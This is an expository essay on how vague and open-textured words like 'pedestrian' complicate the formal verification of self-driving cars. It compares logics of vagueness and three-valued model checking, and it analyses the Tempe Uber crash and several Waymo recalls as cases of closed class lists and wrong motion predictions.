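Williamson's explanation relies on a margin for error. Suppose frame 47 is the last one that shows a cyclist. Someone who looks at it and says "cyclist" is right, but they would have said the same about frame 48, which looks almost identical, and been wrong. They were right by luck, so they didn't know. A person can therefore know that a frame shows a cyclist only if the next frame shows one too. He holds that the boundary's position depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in a way that is as hard to predict as the weather months ahead.

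This view has the advantage of requiring no change to logic. Premise 2 of the sorites is false, and every proof a verifier can produce remains valid. Critics find the hidden boundary unbelievable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hartry Field's remark that no rational person can fear having just passed the threshold into old age, which would be odd if such a threshold existed. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bet against each possible threshold in turn would lose one of the bets. But this reply assumes that the person became old at a particular moment, which critics deny.

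If Williamson is right, something does determine which formula for "pedestrian" is correct, and the stronger claim considered earlier is false. Engineers would gain little from this, because near the boundary nobody could ever tell the correct formula from the alternatives.

### Degrees, a third value and sharpenings

The other main proposals change the rules for truth. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, replaces true and false with degrees. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) gives the standard definition. A fuzzy set A has a membership function μ, which assigns each x a number μ(x) from 0 to 1. For "cyclist", the function could be 1 up to frame 30 and then fall in equal steps to 0 at frame 60:

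μ(n) = (60 − n)/30 for n from 30 to 60

The figure in frame 45 is then a cyclist to degree 0.5. If the degree for "pedestrian" is one minus the degree for "cyclist", he is also a pedestrian to degree 0.5.

Fuzzy logic also needs rules for combining degrees, and there are several sets to choose from. Zadeh used the minimum and maximum for "and" and "or". Another set goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who worked on logics with more than two values in the 1920s. If A has degree a and B has degree b, the rules are:

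| | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 1 − a | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz, strong version | 1 − a | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

The rule for "if" in the first row treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". All these rules agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1.

Łukasiewicz's "if" gives an attractive account of the sorites. From frame 30 to frame 60, the degree of "cyclist" drops by 1/30 per frame, so every step "if frame n, then frame n + 1" has a degree of at least 29/30, or about 0.97. People accept premise 2 because each of its steps is almost true, but 30 small losses add up to a false conclusion. The other "if" does worse because it gives the step from frame 45 to frame 46 a degree of max(0.5, 0.47) = 0.5, although that step sounds as plausible as any other.

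It is hard to say what determines the degrees. Hairs can be counted and heights measured, but Fine doubts that degrees make much sense for words such as "chair" and "game", which are vague in several ways at once. "Cyclist" is another such word. In a second film, a rider might keep both feet on the pedals while a friend walks alongside and pushes the bicycle. The way people use the word doesn't determine whether this rider is a cyclist to degree 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, or whether he is more of a cyclist than the man in frame 45.

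Three-valued logic does not require choosing a numerical degree of truth for borderline cases. The best-known version, by the American logician Stephen Kleene, adds the value "undecided" between false and true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves "undecided" unchanged. These are Zadeh's rules with 0.5 as the only intermediate degree. "The figure is a cyclist" is true up to frame 30, undecided from frame 31 to frame 59, and false from frame 60.

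Supervaluationism starts from the different ways of making a vague word precise. Each way, called a sharpening, draws an exact boundary that respects the clear cases. In the film, the first frame with a pedestrian can be any frame from 31 to 60, which gives 30 sharpenings. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Fine, who worked out this view for vague language, compares a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

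On this view, premise 2 of the sorites is false, because every sharpening has a last frame with a cyclist. "There is a last frame with a cyclist" is therefore true, although no particular frame is the last one. Many people find this hard to accept. Fine defends it by arguing that different sharpenings have different last frames, just as "the figure is a cyclist or he isn't" is true because of its first half on some sharpenings and its second half on others.

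### Frame 45 and a car that does not slow

The logics give different answers to a question a verifier might face. Suppose a car must slow down for pedestrians and cyclists:

(Ped ∨ Cyc) → Slow

Slow is precise, like Brake. The figure from frame 45 is ahead, and the car does not slow, so Slow is false (0). Has the car violated the rule?

With the maximum for "or", Ped ∨ Cyc has degree max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, and the rule has degree max(1 − 0.5, 0) = 0.5. In Kleene's logic, the rule is undecided. This seems wrong, because the only doubt is whether the figure is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the car had to slow down in either case. Supervaluationism gives the intuitive answer that the rule is false, because every sharpening makes the figure either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the rule is violated either way. An epistemicist reaches the same verdict, because on that view the figure is one or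 the other even if nobody can know which.

Within fuzzy logic, Łukasiewicz's strong "or" solves the problem for this rule, but it also makes "he is a pedestrian or he is a pedestrian" fully true when "he is a pedestrian" is only half true. For the rule, Ped ∨ Cyc has the value min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the rule has degree min(1, 1 − 1 + 0) = 0.

| | Ped ∨ Ped | Ped ∨ Cyc | (Ped ∨ Cyc) → Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
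| Minimum and maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz, strong version | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kleene | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Supervaluationism | neither true nor false | true | false |
| Epistemicism | true or false, but unknowable | true | false |

Changing the rule for "or" doesn't help if the rule still depends only on the truth values of the two statements it joins. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "Pink or pink" is as doubtful as "pink", but "pink or red" is true if the colours in question are all one or the other. Both sentences combine two statements with the same intermediate value, so such a rule must give them the same result, however many intermediate values there are. The rule doesn't account for the connection between the words, which Fine calls a penumbral connection. When the boundary of "pink" moves, the boundary of "red" moves with it.

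Łukasiewicz's "or" happens to give the right value for frame 45 because the two categories exclude each other and cover all the cases, so their degrees add up to 1. It goes wrong for words that aren't related in this way. Suppose the rider is also a borderline case of a child, to degree 0.5. "He is a pedestrian or a child" then gets the value 1, even though one can reasonably sharpen both words so that he is an adult cyclist and the sentence is false.

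The supervaluationist answer also depends on the assumption that every sharpening makes the figure either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Someone could object that a person with one leg over a stationary bicycle is neither. If even one admissible sharpening puts him in neither category, the rule is satisfied on that sharpening and is no longer false overall. An engineer who wants the rule to be false overall has to write the connection between the two categories into the specification, for example by defining a cyclist as any person with a bicycle who is not a pedestrian.

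If the car does slow down, all five approaches make the rule true, so a cautious engineer might treat every verdict except "true" as a failure. Kleene's logic would then also flag a car that doesn't slow down. But this policy would produce false alarms in other checks. For example, a consistency check that everyone with a bicycle is either a pedestrian or a cyclist would fail at frame 45, even if the specification defines the two words so that no one is left out.

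Supervaluationism also fits existing tools better. As Fine shows, every argument that is valid in ordinary logic stays valid, so a prover can still split a proof into the cases "Ped" and "not Ped". That step is not valid in fuzzy logic with minimum and maximum, because "Ped or not Ped" has degree 0.5 at frame 45. The exception is specifications that contain the word "definitely". "He is a pedestrian" entails "he is definitely a pedestrian", because a sentence that is true on every sharpening is definitely true. But "if he is a pedestrian, he is definitely a pedestrian" is not valid, because it fails for borderline cases. A prover that assumes A, derives B and concludes "if A then B" would therefore make mistakes in such a specification.

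### Graded requirements

Software engineers have used fuzzy logic in specifications mainly to relax requirements. Whittle and colleagues designed the language RELAX for systems that have to adapt to changing conditions. In one example, an office synchronises the contact lists on Alice's devices. Originally, synchronisation shall start when Alice enters the room and run every 30 minutes after that. In the relaxed version, it shall start "as early as possible" after she enters and run at intervals "as close as possible to" 30 minutes. The semantics comes from a fuzzy temporal logic, in which "as early as possible" means roughly "at zero time". Engineers keep requirements that must always be met in their strict form.

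These operators grade times, frequencies and quantities, which are already numbers. In a driving specification, they could replace "the car shall slow within half a second of a pedestrian stepping into the road" with "the car shall slow as early as possible after a pedestrian steps into the road". This makes the timing flexible but leaves "pedestrian" as vague as before.

*RELAX* makes the link between sensors and the world unusually explicit. Each relaxed requirement lists the relevant properties of the environment (ENV), the things the system can monitor (MON) and the relation between them (REL). In the office example, the relation is "motion sensors provide location of Alice". For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding line would be "camera provides pedestrians", which identifies the semantic gap but does not close it. No logic of vagueness closes it either, because each one assumes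 a value for Ped in a given scene and cannot compute that value from pixels.

The more recent *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) adds fuzzy logic to Boolean rules so that an autonomous system can use ethical requirements while it runs, including when two of them conflict. It criticises earlier fuzzy approaches as conceptual, descriptive or limited to assessing risk. Fuzzy degrees suit ethical requirements because a rule about privacy may matter more or less depending on the situation, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a rule about pedestrians applied in the first place.

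Fuzzy rules are also useful for training neural networks. Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, adjust networks so that a set of formulas becomes as true as possible. A common choice of rules gives "A or B" the value a + b − ab and "if A then B" the value 1 − a + ab. At frame 45, Ped ∨ Cyc has the value 0.75 and the rule about slowing has 0.25. Ped ∨ Ped also gets 0.75, so Fine's objection applies here too. This matters less for training, where the number is only used to find which changes to the network would help, but it would be a mistake to report 0.25 to a safety regulator as the extent to which the car obeyed the rule.

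The margin in signal temporal logic, which Dreossi and colleagues used in their search for braking failures, resembles a degree of truth because both are combined using minimum and maximum, but it measures the distance from a violation. A requirement with a margin of 2 metres is simply true, and it would stay true if every distance in the run were up to 2 metres shorter. A requirement with a negative margin, even of a centimetre, is simply false. "Not" changes the sign of the margin, so if A has margin r, "A or not A" has the larger of r and −r, which is positive unless r is 0. The margin therefore presupposes a sharp boundary, which vague words lack. To give the figure in frame 45 a margin for "pedestrian", one would first have to decide exactly what counts as a pedestrian.

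### Checking with unknown values

Three-valued logic has a longer record in verification, mostly as a way to handle missing information. In *Generalized Model Checking*, Bruns and Godefroid (2000) consider systems too large to examine completely. They model such a system as a set of states with transitions between them, where each basic statement is true, false or unknown at each state. They evaluate formulas with Kleene's rules. A formula that comes out true or false keeps that value whatever the unknowns turn out to be.

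This kind of checking is cheap. It takes at most two runs of an ordinary model checker, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a temporal formula. One run fills in the unknowns pessimistically and the other optimistically. If the formula is true even in the pessimistic run, it is true. If it is false even in the optimistic run, it is false. Otherwise the result is "unknown". To apply this to the car at frame 45, one rewrites the rule as

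(¬Ped ∧ ¬Cyc) ∨ Slow

and the optimistic run makes both ¬Ped and ¬Cyc true. The rule then holds, because the figure has become neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. In the pessimistic run the rule fails, so the result is "unknown".

Bruns and Godefroid noticed that Kleene's rules return "unknown" too often. If p is unknown, so is "p or not p", even though that formula is true whether p is true or false. They therefore proposed a "thorough semantics", in which a formula is true if it is true in every completion of the model, false if it is false in every completion, and unknown otherwise. This has the same form as supervaluationism, with completions in place of sharpenings.

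*LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) illustrates the advantage of the thorough semantics with a small program. The program sets x to 1 and y to 0, then sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), and finally resets them to 1 and 0. The function f is unknown, except that it returns whole numbers. The formula to check is "y is odd at the next step, and at every step x is odd or y is not". After the second assignment x is even, so the formula requires y to be both odd and not odd, which is impossible for any f. The thorough semantics therefore returns "false", while a checker with Kleene's rules returns "unknown" because it evaluates the two statements about y separately.

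The extra precision can take much more computing time, whereas checking with Kleene's rules takes about as long as ordinary model checking. For formulas of linear temporal logic, Bruns and Godefroid placed the problem in the class EXPTIME, where the worst-case time grows exponentially. Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof and showed that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, a class in which the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. Going from n = 4 to n = 5 raises this number from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. The problem is more manageable in practice than these figures suggest, because formulas are usually short, and for a fixed formula the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Godefroid and Piterman also describe a variant that compares models by their runs alone. Its time grows more slowly with the length of the formula and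 only linearly with the size of the model.

The thorough semantics still doesn't give the supervaluationist answer for the car at frame 45. Its completions fill in each unknown statement separately, so one of them makes Ped and Cyc both false, and the rule about slowing is "unknown" again. An engineer can fix this by writing Cyc as ¬Ped for people with bicycles, which turns the condition into Ped ∨ ¬Ped. The checker can also test whether any completion satisfies both the rule and the statement that exactly one of Ped and Cyc is true. If none does, the car has violated the rule on every sharpening where exactly one of them is true.

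Some programs that monitor a system while it runs also use a third value. In a logic by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, the verdict on a run so far is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For G(Ped → Brake), the verdict stays inconclusive until the first violation. This third value concerns the future, so waiting may resolve it. But seeing that the man is clearly a pedestrian a second later doesn't settle whether he was one in frame 45.

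### One sharpening for a whole run

Requirements on driving cover many steps, so it matters whether the boundary of "pedestrian" may move between one step and the next. Suppose the car must leave plenty of room beside cyclists and slow down for pedestrians:

G((Cyc → Room) ∧ (Ped → Slow))

A man sits on a stopped bicycle with one foot on the ground and doesn't move during the two time steps a car takes to pass him. At step 1 the car leaves him room but doesn't slow down, and at step 2 it slows down but doesn't leave him room.

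| Step | Room | Slow | If he is a cyclist | If he is a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | satisfied | violated |
| 2 | false | true | violated | satisfied |

If one sharpening must apply to the whole run, the car violates the rule, at step 2 if the man is a cyclist and at step 1 if he is a pedestrian. If each step may have its own sharpening, the man can count as a cyclist at step 1 and a pedestrian at step 2, and the car complies. The rule is then neither true nor false, because some choices of sharpenings satisfy it and others violate it.

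The first reading is the right one for a safety requirement. The man is in the same position at both steps, so nothing could justify calling him a cyclist at one and a pedestrian at the other. Supervaluationism requires the same consistency within a single sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it agrees with ordinary logic only if each word keeps one interpretation throughout. An ambiguous word can change meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank."

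Bruns and Godefroid's completions need not meet this condition. If the model represents the waiting man as a single state that repeats, a completion may make Ped true on one visit to that state and false on the next. This is reasonable when information about a program is missing, since an unrecorded value may well change. For a vague word, the engineer has to add the constraint that similar figures be treated similarly.

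This constraint can also make checking easier. In the film of the dismounting rider, 29 frames are borderline. If each frame can be classified separately, there are 2²⁹ (about 537 million) completions. If the figure changes from cyclist to pedestrian only once, there are 30 sharpenings, and an ordinary model checker can check them one at a time. Real traffic is harder to check, because ten independent borderline figures like this one would give 30¹⁰ combinations, and words that are vague in several ways have no single scale along which to move the boundary.

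### Where the borderline cases begin

So far, the borderline cases have begun at frame 31, but no one could defend that exact number. In some frames, people would hesitate even to call the figure borderline, so "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

Every logic that replaces one boundary with several has an awkward problem, because the new boundaries are sharp too. Kleene's logic replaces the sharp line between true and false with two, one on each side of "undecided". Fuzzy logic has infinitely many, such as the line between frames for which a statement is true to a degree of at least 0.9 and the rest. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers defenders the reply that a three-sided polygon is a bad model of a circle, but the model improves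 with each added side. This is a good defence of fuzzy logic as a model of vague language, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number the model produces.

Fine also objects that degrees between 0 and 1 can't express that someone is clearly a borderline case. In the film, frame 45 is definitely borderline and frame 31 only doubtfully so, but fuzzy logic records only 0.5 and 0.97. Supervaluationism has a similar problem, because "admissible sharpening" is vague. Fine responds by letting the choice of sharpenings vary, then the choice of those choices, and so on.

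Some philosophers consider higher-order vagueness an illusion, partly because nobody talks about borderline borderline cases in everyday life. In *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, Bobzien (2013) replies that the arguments against it confuse two kinds of borderline borderline case, and that separating the two removes the supposed paradoxes.

Verification can proceed without settling this debate. Fine mentions the option of counting anything that looks at all borderline as clearly borderline. In the film, an engineer could let the first pedestrian be in any frame from 21 to 70, which gives 50 sharpenings instead of 30. Any statement that is true on all 50, or false on all 50, has the same value on the original 30. Drawing the borderline region too widely therefore produces more undecided verdicts but no wrong ones. Kleene's logic also has this property, but fuzzy logic has nothing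 comparable, because changing a degree from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a specification neither more nor less cautious.

### What the car does at frame 45

A planner can't return "undecided". At each step it has to command some speed and direction, whatever the status of the figure ahead.

Fuzzy logic can translate a degree of truth into a degree of braking, but it can also count too little braking as fully correct. Suppose a man is a pedestrian to degree 0.5 and a cyclist to degree 0.5, and the car brakes half as hard as it should, so that Slow also has degree 0.5. With the maximum for "or" and Łukasiewicz's "if", the rule (Ped ∨ Cyc) → Slow has the value min(1, 1 − 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The car satisfies the rule completely, although it should have slowed fully for him under either description. The alternative is to apply a threshold, such as "treat the figure as a pedestrian from 0.5 upwards". This gives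 a clear decision, but it is one particular sharpening, and the degrees give no reason to choose it over another.

A planner can apply supervaluationism by choosing an action that satisfies the requirements on every sharpening. If the car both slows down and leaves room for the man on the stopped bicycle, it complies whether he is a cyclist or a pedestrian, so the planner doesn't have to classify him. Braking for any object in the car's path applies the same idea to many more categories.

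Such an action doesn't always exist. Suppose the manufacturer also wants to avoid needless stops, and requires the car to stop at a crossing if and only if a pedestrian is waiting there. At frame 45, stopping violates this requirement on some sharpenings and driving on violates it on the others. Logic alone doesn't determine which action is better, but the manufacturer can compare the consequences. A needless stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, while failing to stop could kill someone. An epistemicist can make the same comparison, and would call it a decision under uncertainty.

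The manufacturer could instead write a sharp boundary into the specification, for example that a rider becomes a pedestrian when both feet are on the ground on the same side of the bicycle. But the law still uses the vague word. If a court later decides that the man became a pedestrian when he left the saddle, a proof based on the manufacturer's boundary no longer shows that the car obeyed the law, while a proof that covers every sharpening still does.

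## Open texture and objects no one foresaw

A manufacturer can settle the borderline cases it knows about by decree, but its rule may still not settle a kind of case that nobody foresaw. Suppose the rule defines a pedestrian as a person whose feet carry them along the ground. Years later, someone comes down the street in a motorised exoskeleton that walks for its wearer and keeps the wearer's feet just off the road. If no such exoskeleton existed when the manufacturer wrote the rule, the rule had no borderline case of this sort then, but it gives no clear answer now. Open texture is the possibility that cases like this can arise for a concept, however carefully people have defined it.

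### Waismann's cat

The idea of open texture comes from Friedrich Waismann's 1945 paper *Verifiability*, reprinted in a 1968 collection. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by looking at it, stroking it and getting it to purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. He asks whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. In another example, a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. The way people use "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle these cases, because nobody has ever needed to decide them.

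Waismann argued against verificationism, which ties the meaning of a statement to the way one would verify it. According to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how an empirical word applies in all possible situations, because people can't envisage them all. Therefore, no series of checks can conclusively verify "there is a cat next door".

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people hesitate over shades that exist today. "Gold" can have open texture even if no existing sample is doubtful. He thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. In the film of the dismounting rider, a rule about the position of the feet settles every frame, but no rule is certain to settle every future film.

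In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat raises two different doubts. On the first day, an observer can't know that the animal will grow. This is a limit on knowledge, similar to the ordinary problem of identifying a figure in fog. Once the animal has grown, the observer may know everything about it and still not know whether to call it a cat. Only this second doubt affects what a specification means.

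Strictly speaking, a formula has no open texture, because Ped(x) is either true or false even when x is someone in an exoskeleton. But engineers choose the interpretation of Ped to match the word "pedestrian", and a new kind of case has no established usage to match. Whether the formula is true in that case then depends on how it happened to be worded, and a verifier will not report a problem.

### Vehicles in the park

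The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. His example, in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly forbids an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart's explanation was that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't settled every question about their own aims. Nobody has had to weigh children's fun against the quiet of other visitors until someone brings a toy car to the park, and then a court has to choose.

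Some of Hart's cases are better examples of vagueness than of open texture. Bicycles were common in 1958, so lawmakers could have mentioned them. An electric delivery robot would be a purer case of open texture, since lawmakers then had no reason to think of one.

In a reply published the same year, Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. An engineer could therefore define the protected category by its purpose, for instance as "anyone whom a collision with the car could injure". That covers the person in the exoskeleton, the child in the pushchair and the rider on the kick scooter. It also covers people inside other cars, so it can't replace "pedestrian" in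 a rule about crossings.

Hart's judge has time to hear arguments about the toy car after someone has brought it to the park. When a self-driving car meets something new, its software has to produce a command within a fraction of a second, using rules that engineers wrote beforehand.

### A proof over a closed list

Open texture leads to the following argument about proofs for driving systems:

1. The perception function gives each object one label from a fixed list, such as vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist.
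2. The proof shows that the car is safe if every object belongs to a class on the list and moves as the model of that class allows.
3. Roads contain, or will come to contain, objects that belong to no class on the list.
4. So the proof does not cover every road on which the car will drive.

The argument is valid, and premise 3 is hard to deny. Rental fleets of electric scooters spread through cities within a few years of 2017, after engineers had drawn up the class lists for several well-known driving datasets. Premise 1 is true of most modular designs. A model that accepts any phrase, such as SAM 3, has no fixed class list, but someone still has to choose the phrases and supply a motion model for each.

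The safety requirement in the review by Zheng and colleagues has the same structure, with a set of safe states for each mode in place of a model for each class. One of their examples has two modes, "clear" and "blocked", depending on whether something hides part of the road from the car. If the road were in some third condition, the requirement would hold whatever the car did, because it constrains the car only in the two listed modes. The framework rules out this case by assuming that the mode always comes from the fixed set, so it does not cover the events that open texture concerns, whose form nobody knows in advance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, describing contingencies as typically "known unknowns", events whose form engineers know at design time but whose timing and likelihood are uncertain.

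A theorem about vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists remains true after delivery robots arrive, but it then covers less of the car's driving, and nothing in the proof measures how much less.

### What "other" does next

There is an obvious repair, which is to add one more class:

Other(x) ↔ ¬Vehicle(x) ∧ ¬Pedestrian(x) ∧ ¬Cyclist(x)

Logically, the list now covers everything, including things nobody has invented yet. This makes premise 3 false. But premise 2 now requires a model of how objects in the "other" category move, and by definition engineers know only that these objects don't belong to any of the named categories.

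Take the car from the earlier braking example, which travels at 20 metres per second and needs 20 metres to stop. Its last chance to stop for an object beside its path comes 20 metres before it reaches the object. If it doesn't brake there, it passes the object one second later. It must therefore brake if the object could move into its path within that second. (This ignores reaction time and the width of the car.) The answer depends on the top speed that engineers assume for "other":

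| Assumed top speed of "other" | The car must brake for unknown objects within |
|---|---|
| 0 (stationary) | 0 m of its path |
| 2 m/s (walking pace) | 2 m |
| 15 m/s (city traffic) | 15 m |

Under the first assumption, the car ignores everything that isn't already in its way, and under the last, it brakes for every unfamiliar bin or sculpture on either pavement. Any assumption between these is a guess about how objects no one has seen will move, but physical limits on speed and acceleration make it a better guess than one about what those objects are.

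Another weakness of the catch-all class is that assigning objects to it requires a network, since no formula over raw input defines Vehicle, Pedestrian or Cyclist. The network may give an unfamiliar object one of these labels instead of "other", and the proof would then use the wrong model of motion without any sign of the error.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The self-driving test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, had a class called "other", and Uber's engineers had chosen the first row of the table. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental software. The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded:

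| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
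| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Two design rules explain the last column. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. It also discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so after most label changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the typical goal and predicted that she would move along the left lane. She was walking across the lanes, so both predictions were wrong.

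The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under these limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies because of concern about false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before impact.

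The software had classes for both pedestrians and bicyclists, but it gave her wrong labels, and because it discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, each change led to a wrong prediction. The designers had failed to provide for her behaviour. According to the NTSB, the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Even if the software had labelled her a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her a goal at that spot, although it could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed if it had kept the label for long enough.

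Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version. Uber reported that this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This result is Uber's own, and it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions, because the new version included several other changes. The reasoning behind the change is still sound, because two positions and the time between them give a velocity whatever the object is, even if it fits no existing category.

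### A truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck drove straight ahead in the middle turn lane and did not stop after the collision. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, and nobody was hurt in either collision.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned well to one side, so the pickup travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck, with part of its body in the next lane. The report describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and does not mention a wrong label. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

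Waymo has not published the calculation, but a simplified one shows how such an error can arise. Suppose software assumes that vehicles travel in the direction they point. If a truck moves along its lane at 10 metres per second with its body at 15 degrees to the lane, the software would calculate that it is moving sideways at about 2.6 metres per second. It would predict that after two seconds the truck will be about 5 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane, when the truck will still be partly in the way.

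Whether this is a missing category depends on how finely one divides the list. The class "vehicle" covers both the pickup and the tow truck. A class for "vehicle towed at an angle" would have helped the car more, but hardly anyone would have thought to add it. The filing supports calling this a wrong prediction about a familiar kind of object. The incident also extends the closed-list argument, because engineers can foresee every object involved and still not foresee how those objects will move.

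### Later cases

The clearest candidate for a case of a missing category is a collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024, when a Waymo car turning right hit a sidewalk delivery robot that was crossing the street (TechCrunch, *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024). Landes, relaying TechCrunch's reporting in *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection*, writes that Waymo's system had detected the robot as an "inanimate object" and that the car braked but still made contact at 4 miles per hour. The label is accurate for a robot, but if a planner assumes that inanimate objects are stationary, it has the same effect as "other" had in Tempe.

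Cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve familiar categories. In late 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let cars drive on after stopping for a school bus whose red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a new method of predicting what other road users intend. With that method, the software labeled the bus correctly but sometimes wrongly inferred that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

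In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six passed closure signs on ramps in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says that the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Both explanations concern a category that was already known. But a construction zone is an arrangement of cones, signs and machines rather than a single object like a truck, so software can identify every cone correctly and still miss the zone.

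Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that, in April 2026, detected flood water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The car recognized the hazard but responded inadequately.

In this small, unsystematic set of cases, only the delivery robot looks like an object missing from a list. The evidence is thin, because companies write their own recall filings, and Waymo left the cause field empty in its filings on the towed truck and the construction zones. New kinds of object are also rare, so a few years of driving may not include many. There is therefore little evidence so far that closed lists explain crashes, though the argument that they limit what a proof covers is well supported.

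After several of these incidents, Waymo changed its software to handle the new case, much as Hart's court extends a rule after someone brings a toy car to the park. Waymo began the update for the towed truck nine days after the collisions. Each change produces a different system S, so a proof about the old version would need to be checked again.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

Engineers could avoid waiting for an incident if the car could detect when something in its sensor data is new. Two overlapping lines of research, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, aim to make this possible. An open-set classifier either chooses a class from its list or rejects the input as none of them. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs from the training data in any respect, so it should also respond to a scratched lens or the first snow, even if every object in view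 is familiar. Both methods compute a number for each input and compare it with a threshold.

The simplest number comes from the classifier's own output. A typical network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the largest share as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If no class gets more than, say, 0.7, the software reports "unknown". Here are three objects with invented scores:

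| Object | Scores for vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | Largest share | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Sofa on the road | 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Overturned boat | −2, −6, −7 | 0.98 | −2 |

The threshold rejects the sofa but accepts the boat as a vehicle. All three of the boat's raw scores are low, but softmax only compares them with each other, and the score for "vehicle" is the highest. A threshold of 2 on the largest raw score would reject both objects. Other methods measure how far the network's internal representation of an object lies from those of the training examples. Some also train the network on stand-ins for unknown objects, such as animals and furniture pasted into street scenes.

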